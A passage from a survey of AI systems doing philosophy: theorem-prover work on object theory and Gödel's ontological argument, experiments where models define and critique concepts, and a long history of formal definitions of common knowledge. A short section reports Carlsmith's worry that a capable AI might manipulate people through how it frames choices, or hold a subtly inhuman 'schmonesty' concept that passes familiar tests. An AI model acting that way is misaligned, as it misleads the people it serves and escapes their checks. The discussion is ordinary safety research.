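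Daniel Kirchner encoded the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks proofs and helps people find them, for his master's thesis. *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2017) reports that this work revealed that the paradox could return. The ban did not apply to encoding inside a phrase beginning with "the", so one could define a property by saying that *the thing that is x and encodes a property it does not exemplify* is self-identical. This is true of x exactly when x meets the condition for K, so it brings back the forbidden property.

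To repair the theory, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the assumption that every such expression refers to a property. Object theory already allowed phrases like "the present king of France" to refer to nothing, and they extended this treatment to expressions for properties. They lifted the ban on mentioning encoding, and the paradoxical expressions now fail to refer. The test for this failure relies on the fact that two different abstract objects can exemplify exactly the same properties. If a condition holds of one and not the other, it cannot correspond to a property.

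The encoding also changed the theory in other ways. Zalta had thought the theory guaranteed at least 6 properties. In Kirchner's model, a property assigns true or false to each combination of an object and a possible world. With at least two objects and two worlds, there are at least four combinations and so at least 2⁴ = 16 possible properties. The researchers then proved within object theory that there are at least 16. Kirchner had also treated all formulas alike to simplify the encoding, which suggested that object theory's formulas about encoding could express propositions like any others. Zalta's theory now allows this.

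Kirchner asked whether Isabelle/HOL could represent Zalta's theory, and he used the program to test each rule's consequences. He and his coauthors interpreted the results and call their discovery "a new and important paradox". Zalta revised his theory in response, which shows that the paradox mattered to the person who knew the theory best. Because he was also a coauthor, his revision is weaker evidence of how other philosophers received the work.

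### Recent work with language models

In these cases people designed the framework, and programs helped them correct or simplify it. Recent work on Gödel's argument goes somewhat further. Benzmüller and Scott left three questions open in *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025). One was whether a God-like being that possibly exists must also necessarily exist, assuming only the weaker modal logic S4. Benzmüller suggested in a talk in July 2026 that AI systems might help, and proofs for S4 followed within a day. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller 2026) settles all three questions, with proofs checked in both Isabelle/HOL and Lean.

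Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, tested six conventional provers on statements from the 2025 study. With a minute for each problem, the provers together proved 232 of the 294 known theorems, but none of the ten statements the study had left open.

The first answers to the open questions relied on a loophole. Gödel had written that combining "any number" of positive properties gives a positive property, and "any number", read literally, includes zero. One can choose a collection of properties that is empty in exactly those possible worlds that lack a God-like being, and whose combination amounts to "there is no God-like being". In a world without a God-like being, the collection is empty, so its combination counts as positive. But that combination entails not being God-like, so not being God-like would also be positive. This contradicts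 the axioms, which make being God-like positive. Every possible world therefore contains a God-like being.

Benzmüller found this too easy to be convincing. He proposed that the axiom should cover only combinations of at least two different properties, compared this reading with four others, and proved the answers again. One version of the argument needed a further small change. He directed the work and checked every claim. But he did much of it in continuous interaction with Claude, so it is hard to tell how much of the new axiom was Claude's idea.

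AI agents also exposed a fault in one of Benzmüller's definitions. His encoding of modal logic allows proofs to use properties such as "being at world w", which Gödel's language cannot express, so a theorem proved that way might not be a theorem of Gödel's logic. Benzmüller defined a class of proofs that never substitute such a property into an axiom or definition, and wrote programs to recognize them. He conjectured that the programs would detect any proof that made real use of such a property. In October 2026 Björn Lindheim, using a group of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, produced one that they did not detect. Benzmüller corrected the programs, but the same trick still worked in another part of a proof, so he adopted a stricter condition. Lindheim's agents also answered several of his remaining questions within days.

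Of these cases, this one comes closest to a machine improving a definition, but the agents only found a counterexample. Benzmüller had decided what needed defining, and his definition gave the agents a precise claim to refute.

A more ambitious project is to have AI do the philosophy itself. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a system Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. They report a working prototype that coordinates AI tasks to study sources, develop arguments and consider objections. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can defend or attack that claim, so a critic can accept every premise and still dispute the inference. Pensatura checks formalized arguments in Lean and keeps the results for use or challenge in later inquiries.

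Pensatura currently works on philosophical questions about AI research, and Clay says it processes about 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day. He is asking philosophers to help define when such a system's philosophy would count as a success. Justin Weinberg, who edits the blog that published Clay's account, calls the project an interesting experiment but doubts its assumption that philosophy is a matter of producing answers.

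## Experiments on AI systems defining and criticising concepts

An old way to test a definition is to look for a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about someone who lends you a weapon while sane and demands it back while mad. Returning it would pay a debt but not be just, so the definition fails. Philosophers call such a case a counterexample. When they accept one, they usually repair the definition and then look for a counterexample to the new version.

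A language model can produce a counterexample to a definition, or revise the definition to handle one, in seconds, so it could test a definition of deception against thousands of cases. This would help only if the counterexamples were good and the revisions improved the definition.

### The Counterexample Game

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested language models' ability to define and criticise concepts, using 10 everyday nouns, such as *friend*, and 10 everyday verbs, such as *to lie*. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. A language model then described a case that the definition would misclassify, another model instance revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. The revising model had instructions not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

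In one version, three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) took the steps in random order, for 50 rounds per chain and 6,000 rounds in all. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 took every step, for 10 rounds per chain and 1,200 in all. Opus 4.5 also judged the counterexamples from both versions. To check its judgments, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of Opus's chains.

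One of the concepts was *game*, which Drucker first defined as an activity done for fun. Opus offered the counterexample of a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying the game. Poker is still a game, so the definition was too narrow. All five people, and Opus as judge, accepted this counterexample.

After a repair, Opus offered children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game that the new definition left out. As judge, Opus accepted this too, on the grounds that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as a game. Four of the five people rejected it because they thought make-believe without rules is not a game. If they were right, changing the definition to include it would have made the definition worse. But five academics from one university are a small sample of English speakers, and others may well side with Opus.

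Opus was generally more lenient than the five human raters. It accepted 60% of the 60 counterexamples, while the raters accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and a rater, Opus accepted the counterexample.

Human raters also disagreed with one another. One definition of *accuse* was, roughly, saying that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample. The fourth thought the definition already covered the case, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous because it could require either that the act was wrong or only that the speaker presents it as wrong.

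Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each person. Although Opus applied a lower standard than people did, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### Longer definitions that were no more accurate

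Repeating the process did not improve the definitions. In the chains with three models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. Opus's accuracy ratings for the definitions rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%.

The definitions' accuracy stopped rising, which suggests that the share of valid counterexamples did not fall because better definitions left fewer mistakes to find. However, no person rated the definitions' accuracy, so this finding depends entirely on Opus's ratings.

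Drucker and Mahowald also tracked which requirements Opus added and dropped as it revised its own definitions. Nearly every definition of *forgive* required giving up resentment. In the chains for *expert*, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs barely changed how many of their counterexamples were valid.

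Part of the problem was that many repairs responded to bad counterexamples. Even when the counterexample was good, the revising model often just added an exception, despite its instructions. The design of the experiment may also have contributed, because the revising model always had to change the definition, whereas a philosopher can reject a bad counterexample and leave the definition alone.

Nobody has had people play the game under the same rules, so it is unclear whether they would do better than the models in 50 quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their accounts of causation, for example, but over a much longer time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

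The experiment also can't fully separate skill from memory. Philosophers have written a great deal about lying, consent and knowledge, and Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may define these concepts fairly well because they were trained on that work. Similarly, if an AI system proposed a definition of deception that handled every well-known counterexample, it might have learned those cases and fitted the definition to them, so new cases would be a better test.

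### When a definition can overrule a case

Testing a definition against cases is a good way to find out whether it is unfaithful to the original concept. The misread timetable counts against the crude definition of deception whether a person or a machine proposed it. But a definition that fails a case is not always faulty, because an explication only has to be similar enough to the old concept to serve its purpose.

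Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, says in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophers usually give intuitions about cases substantial but limited weight. If a general principle is simple and appealing enough, they may keep it and give up an intuition that conflicts with it. They aim for a *reflective equilibrium*, in which their principles and their verdicts on cases fit together after they have adjusted both. Two careful philosophers can still reach different conclusions because they adjusted different principles or verdicts.

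Consider the moth whose wings look like bark. Someone who defines deception as intentionally causing false beliefs could respond to the moth in several ways:

- They could change the definition to include the moth, while still excluding honest mistakes.
- They could keep the definition and deny that the moth deceives anyone.
- They could distinguish two concepts, one for people and one for biology, as Carnap did with confirmation.

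A revised definition might be "causing false beliefs intentionally, or through a trait that evolved because it misleads". This handles both the moth and the timetable, but it is longer and leaves unclear what its two halves have in common. The definitions in the Counterexample Game tended to get longer in this way. A system that could also reject cases and split concepts might do better, but it would need some account of what the definition was for.

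David Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, suggests in *AI for Philosophy* that AI agents could formalize large numbers of published theories and use software to construct counterexamples to them. He knows of no well-documented case in which AI has solved a philosophical problem, but he is optimistic. He thinks that AI systems are already inventive enough to explore many formalizations and test each one, and that spending more on computing would give better results.

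Generating more counterexamples also produces more bad ones. If experts accepted 32% of them, as they did in the Counterexample Game, somebody would have to find and discard about 680 of every 1,000. This is less of a problem when the target is a formal claim. When Lindheim's agents produced a counterexample to Benzmüller's conjecture about his own definition, it could be checked by running his programs. Strohmaier expects AI to be most useful in areas where results can be verified in this way, such as decision theory and formal epistemology. But using a program to check what follows from a definition of deception does not establish that the moth deceives the bird.

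### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

Philosophers rarely settle which theory is right, but people on both sides of a debate often agree that a particular objection is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this fact to measure how well language models judge philosophical arguments. They focused on questions with no accessible answer and no accepted method, but where people can make progress by debating. One of their examples is whether a formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept.

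The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other topics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored each one from 0 to 1 on several scales, including:

- centrality, or how much the text depends on the claims under attack
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness, or how much of what the critique says is true
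- clarity, or how well a careful reader can tell what it means

They also gave an overall score. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people rated smaller numbers of them.

One text argues that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

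One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her whether or not she is right. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

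Cooper and colleagues call Opus 4's mistake fairly typical, in that the model reached the wrong conclusion with little reasoning. It found an "ought" in the premise and treated this as a well-known fallacy, without checking whether the premise asserted the "ought" or only reported it. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some, but not all, of these failures.

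GPT-5 was the best of the models. The table shows how far its scores, and those of three people besides Cooper who rated the same critiques, were from Cooper's first ratings. The gap is a weighted average of the differences on the rating scales, so a lower number means closer agreement with Cooper.

| Person | Critiques in common with Cooper | Person's gap | GPT-5's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
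| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's judgments were further from Cooper's than any of these people's were, though Cooper and colleagues thought the top models were beginning to get close to expert performance. The scores may overstate the models' ability to judge critiques. Critiques written by models were usually weak and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognizing the style. But the researchers also made the dataset harder by deliberately including critiques on which their best model judges disagreed.

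Six people also rated some or all of a test set of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they resolved most of their large disagreements. In one case they largely agreed on how strong a critique was despite opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. If the same can happen with a proposed definition of agency, people might agree on which objections are good without agreeing on what agency is.

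One of the three large disagreements that remained was over a critique of a definition of freedom. The text claims that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. By the text's definition, only the second person is unfree to walk. According to the critique, it is odd that two people in the same condition should differ in freedom. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and further discussion did not settle this. Judging an objection to a definition that rests on a case may require the same intuition that people disagree about.

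### Whether AI systems would extend concepts as people would

A formal definition applies to cases its author never considered, so choosing one means deciding how to extend a concept. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to do a great deal of this, and he is interested in whether they will do it in ways people would endorse on reflection. He calls extending concepts in those ways "human-like philosophy" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept such as honesty. People may still care about extending it in their own way, even if they cannot say exactly what that way is.

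Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system's capability to do philosophy in the way that people would endorse from its disposition to do so. He expects the capability to arrive by default, since an AI that is better than people at everything will also be better at this. Such a system could work out how people would extend their concepts, but it might extend its own differently. He therefore considers disposition the main challenge, although earlier and weaker systems may need special training to become good at philosophy in time to be useful.

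His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case, and a very capable AI would face choices much stranger than either. It could not always ask people what to do, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might not be enough time. The AI might also be able to predict how people's answers would change depending on how it described the situation, so choosing a description would itself raise the question of manipulation.

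Testing a machine's framework against familiar cases may not show whether it captures the human concept. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". It agrees with ordinary honesty in most cases but differs in some unusual ones. A formal definition of schmonesty could therefore pass every test that used familiar cases. To tell it apart from honesty, people would have to test it on unusual cases, where they are less sure of their own verdicts and may not understand the situation.

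AI systems also might not become capable of good philosophy by default. Carlsmith's argument assumes an AI that is better than people across the board, but AI systems could become far better than people at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, without becoming much better at philosophy. Carlsmith points out that philosophers never get empirical feedback. Forecasters can practise on past predictions whose outcomes are known. Philosophers can learn which views people came to agree on, but that doesn't tell them whether those views are right. He thinks this may make it hard to get good philosophy out of an AI that is capable of it, but the same lack of feedback could also prevent an AI from becoming capable in the first place.

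The results from Cooper and colleagues give some support to both sides. They compared models with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that companies train largely on mathematics and code. Thinking sometimes improved and sometimes worsened a model's judgments of critiques, generally by a small amount. The researchers' best guess is that this training doesn't carry over to philosophical questions.

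But newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues looked at pairs of critiques of the same text. Whenever a model preferred the critique that Cooper had scored lower, they counted the difference between Cooper's two scores as an error. The average error was 0.127 for GPT-4.1 and 0.080 for GPT-5, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. So general progress does seem to have improved the models' philosophical judgment, at least up to August 2025, when the newest of them came out.

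Without empirical feedback, researchers mostly have to rely on the judgment of philosophers, whose standards can change as they learn more about AI. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years and had them assess anonymized answers to philosophical questions. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognized its formal competence, but they also distinguished this more sharply from what they considered genuine philosophical thinking. They may have raised their standards to exclude AI, or they may have come to see more clearly what the answers lacked.

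The *AI Philosophy Competition* is a larger test of this kind and is still under way. It invited essays written primarily by AI on any philosophical topic, and its judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Branden Fitelson. The organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The rules allow some human guidance, so each entrant must also submit a report on how they produced the essays, which should help the judges tell how much of a good idea came from the AI.

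## Independent formalizations of common knowledge

Testing a definition against cases relies on people's intuitions about each case. Separate people reaching the same result is a different kind of evidence, because the result is less likely to come from one person's habits or favourite mathematics. Common knowledge is a promising human example, because a sociologist, several philosophers, an economist and two computer scientists all defined it within about twenty years.

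A puzzle about muddy children illustrates what they were trying to define. Halpern and Moses (1990) discuss a version of it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. In a simple case, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes at once, and Bob reasons the same way about her.

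Without the announcement, Alice and Bob would have gone on saying no forever, even though both could already see that someone was muddy. Alice didn't know whether Bob knew this. For all she could tell, she was clean and Bob saw no mud. They heard the announcement together, so each learned that the other knew, that the other knew that they knew, and so on.

### Who knew whose work

Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari give a history of the concept in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). J. E. Littlewood published a puzzle like this one in 1953 and remarked that it was already well known. In 1960 Thomas Schelling wrote about a couple who lose each other in a department store and must each guess where the other will expect them to go.

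Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report. The published version, *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969), used algebra to model sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks...". The philosopher David Lewis defined common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969) and used it to explain how people coordinate. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer gave a definition in 1972, as did the economist Robert Aumann in 1976 and the philosopher Gilbert Harman in 1977. Jon Barwise made Harman's informal proposal precise in 1988.

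Vanderschraaf and Sillari write that Schiffer, Aumann and Harman worked "independently", but give no evidence for this, and in Harman's case it is doubtful. Lederman's survey *Common Knowledge* (2017) cites Harman's 1974 review of Schiffer's book. Harman had therefore read Schiffer's account before he published his own, and may have devised his in response.

Aumann is more likely to have developed the idea independently of the philosophers, since he was working on a problem about probability and used different mathematics. He used Lewis's term, but "common knowledge" is an ordinary English phrase that he could easily have chosen himself.

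Friedell's report came first, but few people seem to have noticed it for a long time. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* named Lewis as the first to analyse the concept explicitly. Vanderschraaf and Sillari thank three colleagues in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Common Knowledge* for telling them about Friedell. This neglect makes it less likely that later researchers copied him.

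The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses first presented their work in 1984 and cited Aumann, so they were extending an existing idea to networks of computers. That leaves three or four plausible separate discoveries, by Friedell, Lewis, Aumann and perhaps Schiffer. These four still shared some background. Schelling's examples were in print before any of them wrote, and Schiffer stated his definition in a logic of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka had published in 1962.

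### Three definitions and one example

The standard definitions start from a set of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it includes every state they cannot rule out.

Suppose there are four states, numbered 1 to 4. Agent A cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Agent B cannot tell 2 from 3, but can identify 1 and 4. The event E is {1, 2, 3}, meaning that the state is not 4. The actual state is 1.

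Schiffer's definition is the familiar infinite list: everyone knows E, everyone knows that everyone knows E, and so on. One can check it a level at a time:

1. A knows E at states 1 and 2, but not at 3, because A cannot rule out 4 there. B knows E at states 1, 2 and 3. So both know E at states 1 and 2.
2. Both know that both know E only at state 1. At state 2, B cannot rule out state 3, where A does not know E.
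3. The third level fails everywhere. At state 1, A cannot rule out state 2, where the second level fails.

So at state 1 everyone knows E, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but E is not common knowledge.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, also introduced the idea as a list, but his formal definition avoids checking infinitely many levels. Each agent's information gives a partition of the states into cells, and the agent cannot distinguish states in the same cell. A's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while B's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. E is common knowledge at state 1 if it contains every state that can be reached from 1 by steps between states that share a cell in either agent's partition. Here A's cell {1, 2} connects 1 to 2, B's cell {2, 3} connects 2 to 3, and A's cell {3, 4} connects 3 to 4. State 4 lies outside E, so E is not common knowledge at state 1.

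If someone now publicly announces whether the state is 4, A can tell 3 from 4. The chain then stops at 3, so E becomes common knowledge. As with the muddy children, the announcement has this effect even though both agents already knew E.

Harman's definition is deliberately circular. People have common knowledge of E when they are in a situation where E is true and everyone knows they are in that situation. Barwise expressed this as a fixed point, a set that a given operation leaves unchanged. The operation takes a set of states X and returns the states at which everyone knows both E and X. The largest fixed point is the set of states at which E is common knowledge.

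Before the announcement, applying the operation to the set of all four states gives {1, 2}. A second application gives {1}, and a third gives the empty set, which further applications leave unchanged, so E is not common knowledge at any state. After the announcement, the operation leaves {1, 2, 3} unchanged, so E is common knowledge at each of those three states.

### Where the definitions come apart

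These definitions are equivalent whenever each agent's information forms a partition. To get from the infinite list to the fixed point, the proof assumes that anyone who knows each item on the list also knows that the whole list is true. This assumption could fail. For example, a person might be able to verify that any given number has some property without ever knowing that all numbers have it.

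Barwise argued that the fixed point is the more general definition, and gave examples in which the infinite list holds but the fixed point does not. In 1999 Aviad Heifetz described the gap more precisely. After all the finite levels, one can add a level in which everyone knows that all the finite levels hold, and continue from there. The fixed point implies every level one could add this way, but no collection of these levels implies the fixed point.

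Lederman notes a similar gap for beliefs held with less than certainty. Someone *p-believes* a claim if they give it a probability of at least p. The list and the fixed point agree when p is 1, but they can differ when p is lower, because someone who is 90% sure of each of ten claims may be much less sure that all ten are true.

This difference has mattered in practice. Halpern and Moses used the infinite list for their basic definition of common knowledge, but used the fixed point for cases where a computer's knowledge depends on how much it can work out.

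### The agreement theorem

Aumann used common knowledge to prove a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different private information. If the probability each of them now gives to some event is common knowledge, the two probabilities must be equal.

The proof is short. Let M be the set of states that one can reach from the actual state through a chain of cells.

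1. If A's probability for the event is common knowledge, it is the same number, q, in every one of A's cells in M.
2. M consists of whole cells of A's partition. The event has probability q within each of them, so it has probability q within M.
3. By the same reasoning, if B's probability is r, the event has probability r within M.
4. The event has only one probability within M, so q equals r.

Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, as Vanderschraaf and Sillari show with an example. There are again four states, now equally likely, and the event is {1, 4}. A's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and B's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. At state 1, A gives the event a probability of 1/2 and B gives it 1/3. A knows B's probability, because B's cell is {1, 2, 3} whether the state is 1 or 2. B knows A's, because it is 1/2 in both of A's cells.

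The theorem doesn't apply because B's probability is not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3, A could not rule out state 4, where B's probability would be 1. So B does not know whether A knows B's probability. Someone with only the concept of everyone knowing something could not have stated the theorem correctly.

Other researchers built on the result. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used it to show that, under similar assumptions, people would not trade purely to speculate. In the same year John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two people who repeatedly tell each other their probabilities and revise them will reach agreement. The theorem makes ordinary disagreement harder to explain. If people disagree openly, either they started from different probabilities or something that seems to be common knowledge is not. Interest in the theorem has lasted,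 and Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* describes a workshop he attended in Paris for its anniversary.

### The coordinated attack

Computer scientists found a different use for the concept. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose if he attacked alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

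Suppose the first general sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. The first general doesn't know that it arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. Now the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so the first must confirm that, and so on. Halpern and Moses give a proof that no number of messages is enough:

1. With no messages delivered, the generals do not attack, because they had no plan to.
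2. Suppose some plan did guarantee a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals would attack.
3. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost.
4. Since the plan guarantees that neither attacks alone, the other general would also attack if it had been lost.
5. So the generals would attack after one message fewer, which contradicts step 2.

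This proof doesn't mention common knowledge, and computer scientists knew the result before Halpern and Moses wrote about it. The concept added an explanation and a more general theorem. Halpern and Moses proved that whenever the generals carry out a guaranteed joint attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that if messages can always fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without them. Two people with accurate clocks can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, for example, but no exchange of unreliable messages can give them common knowledge of a plan. Together, the two results imply that the generals cannot guarantee a joint attack.

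The case also shows why the definition needs an infinite list. Each message that arrives gives the generals one more level, but no finite number of levels is enough. In the muddy children puzzle, by contrast, a finite number equal to the number of muddy children is always enough.

### What Lewis meant

These theorems concern Aumann's concept, and Lewis may have had a different one in mind. In 2003 Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued that the two accounts are radically different and irreconcilable. Lewis wrote about what people have *reason to believe*, which they may not actually believe. He also thought common knowledge needs a basis, some public state of affairs that gives everyone their reasons.

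Suppose a student says aloud to a class, "Peter told me he will be late again." On Cubitt and Sugden's reading, this remark is a basis for common knowledge that Peter will be late if it meets four conditions:

1. If someone makes the remark, everyone present has reason to believe that it was made.
2. The remark gives each person reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it was made.
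3. The remark gives each person reason to believe that Peter will be late.
4. If the remark gives one person reason to believe something, that person has reason to believe that it does the same for the others.

The third and fourth conditions give me reason to believe that the remark indicates to you that Peter will be late. Together with the second condition, they give me reason to believe that you have reason to believe he will be late. The fourth condition then applies to this new conclusion, and so on without end. The four conditions therefore generate an infinite list of such conclusions, and nobody has to think through all of them.

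But the items on this list are not knowledge, because Peter might arrive on time and some of the students might not have been thinking about him. Lewis later called his term unfortunate, since common knowledge in his sense may not be known, and may even be false.

Vanderschraaf had formalized Lewis's account in 1998 using the standard model of knowledge, and proved that it implies the usual infinite list. Cubitt and Sugden object that this version leaves out an important part of what Lewis meant by "indicates". For Lewis, the remark indicates that Peter will be late if a reason to believe the remark was made is thereby a reason to believe he will be late. Vanderschraaf's version requires only that anyone who knows of the remark also knows that Peter will be late. Sillari has since tried to represent the difference between reasons and actual beliefs in a model that still uses possible states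 of the world.

Whether Lewis's definition agrees with Aumann's depends on how one formalizes Lewis. The proof that Vanderschraaf's version implies the infinite list is correct, but it can't show that his version is faithful to what Lewis wrote.

### Whether people ever have common knowledge

Lederman separates the formal concept from the informal one it is meant to capture, which he calls public information. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jane Heal, two people are having dinner when a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and they exchange a grimace. The quarrel is out in the open between them. If one of them drops a piece of potato and the other politely pretends not to notice, both may know that it fell, but that fact is not out in the open.

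Cases like the following, which Lederman takes from Daniel Greco, are one reason to think that public information requires infinitely many levels of knowledge. Students win a prize if they all write down the same US state without consulting one another. If their professor tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write "Maine". If she instead whispers it to each student and says she is telling nobody else, they all know it, but it isn't public. She could also whisper to each student that she is telling everyone, but that only this student knows that. There are then two levels of knowledge, but the information still doesn't seem public, and one can construct similar cases with as many levels as one likes.

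Lederman points out that these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone could hold that four levels are enough, and that the later cases seem not to be public only because people can't follow them. In experiments, people did about as well as chance when they had to remember reports with six nested attitudes.

He makes a more direct attack in another paper. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, imagines two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, on a game show. They can see each other, and they are both looking at a sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. It is surely public between them that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But people's judgments of height vary slightly, and Lederman assumes that they vary by about 3%:

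1. Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 3% shorter to Columba, or 291 cm.
2. Roman knows that if it looks 291 cm tall to Columba, then for all she knows, it looks 3% shorter again to him, or about 282 cm.
3. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, the mast looks 282 cm tall to him.
4. After 37 such steps the height is about 97 cm. For all a person knows, a mast is as tall as it looks, so the 38th level of knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm fails.

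This chain is like the one from state 1 to state 4, but with more links. The percentage doesn't matter, because a smaller one only makes the chain longer. Lederman concludes that facts can be public without being common knowledge, even among ideal reasoners. A variant of the argument suggests that people never have common knowledge of anything.

He does not rely on the more familiar objection that a finite mind cannot know infinitely many things. He knows, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns, and this puts no strain on him.

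The sailboat example is especially awkward for convergence. Lederman lists the definitions of Lewis, Harman and Barwise among those that imply that ideal reasoners have common knowledge of whatever is public between them. If he is right, they agreed on something false about the concept they were trying to define.

Lederman's argument may not apply to Lewis's definition, however, if Cubitt and Sugden have read Lewis correctly. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) argues that Roman can have good reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm without ruling out every chain of possibilities in which it is shorter. Each step of Lederman's argument shows that Roman or Columba cannot rule something out, which is much weaker than showing that they have reason to believe it. Bozdag and Roy conclude that Lewis's notion is a plausible account of publicity. Their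 defence works because Lewis's concept differs from Aumann's, so accepting it means giving up the claim that the two definitions agree.

Thomason treats Lederman's argument as a sophisticated form of scepticism about knowledge, and says that such scepticism needs a philosophical remedy more than a technical one such as a new definition.

### Removing the need for simultaneity

Halpern and Moses had found another problem with the standard definition. When something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so it has to become common knowledge for everyone at exactly the same moment. In practice, people never learn anything at exactly the same moment.

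*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) illustrates this with a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive. The receiver doesn't know when it was sent. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that it has arrived. But if it arrived only then, the receiver can't rule out that it took one second, in which case the sender would not yet be sure it had arrived. The sender has to wait another second to know that the receiver knows that the sender knows it arrived. Each further level takes more time, so the message never becomes common knowledge. By the same reasoning, nothing people say in a video call becomes common knowledge, because the connection has small delays.

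Gonczarowski and Moses solve this by tying each person's knowledge to an event in that person's own history, and these events can happen at different times. The sender, *when sending the message*, knows that the receiver, *when receiving it*, will know that the sender, *when sending it*, knew its content, and so on. If a carrier pigeon always arrives safely but takes between seven and eight hours, its message is common knowledge in the new sense between the sender at departure and the receiver at arrival.

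When nobody's knowledge changes over time, the new definition coincides with the old one. Gonczarowski and Moses also prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for it, so it keeps some of what made the old concept useful. It does not make a coordinated attack possible in the original problem, because the message there may never arrive.

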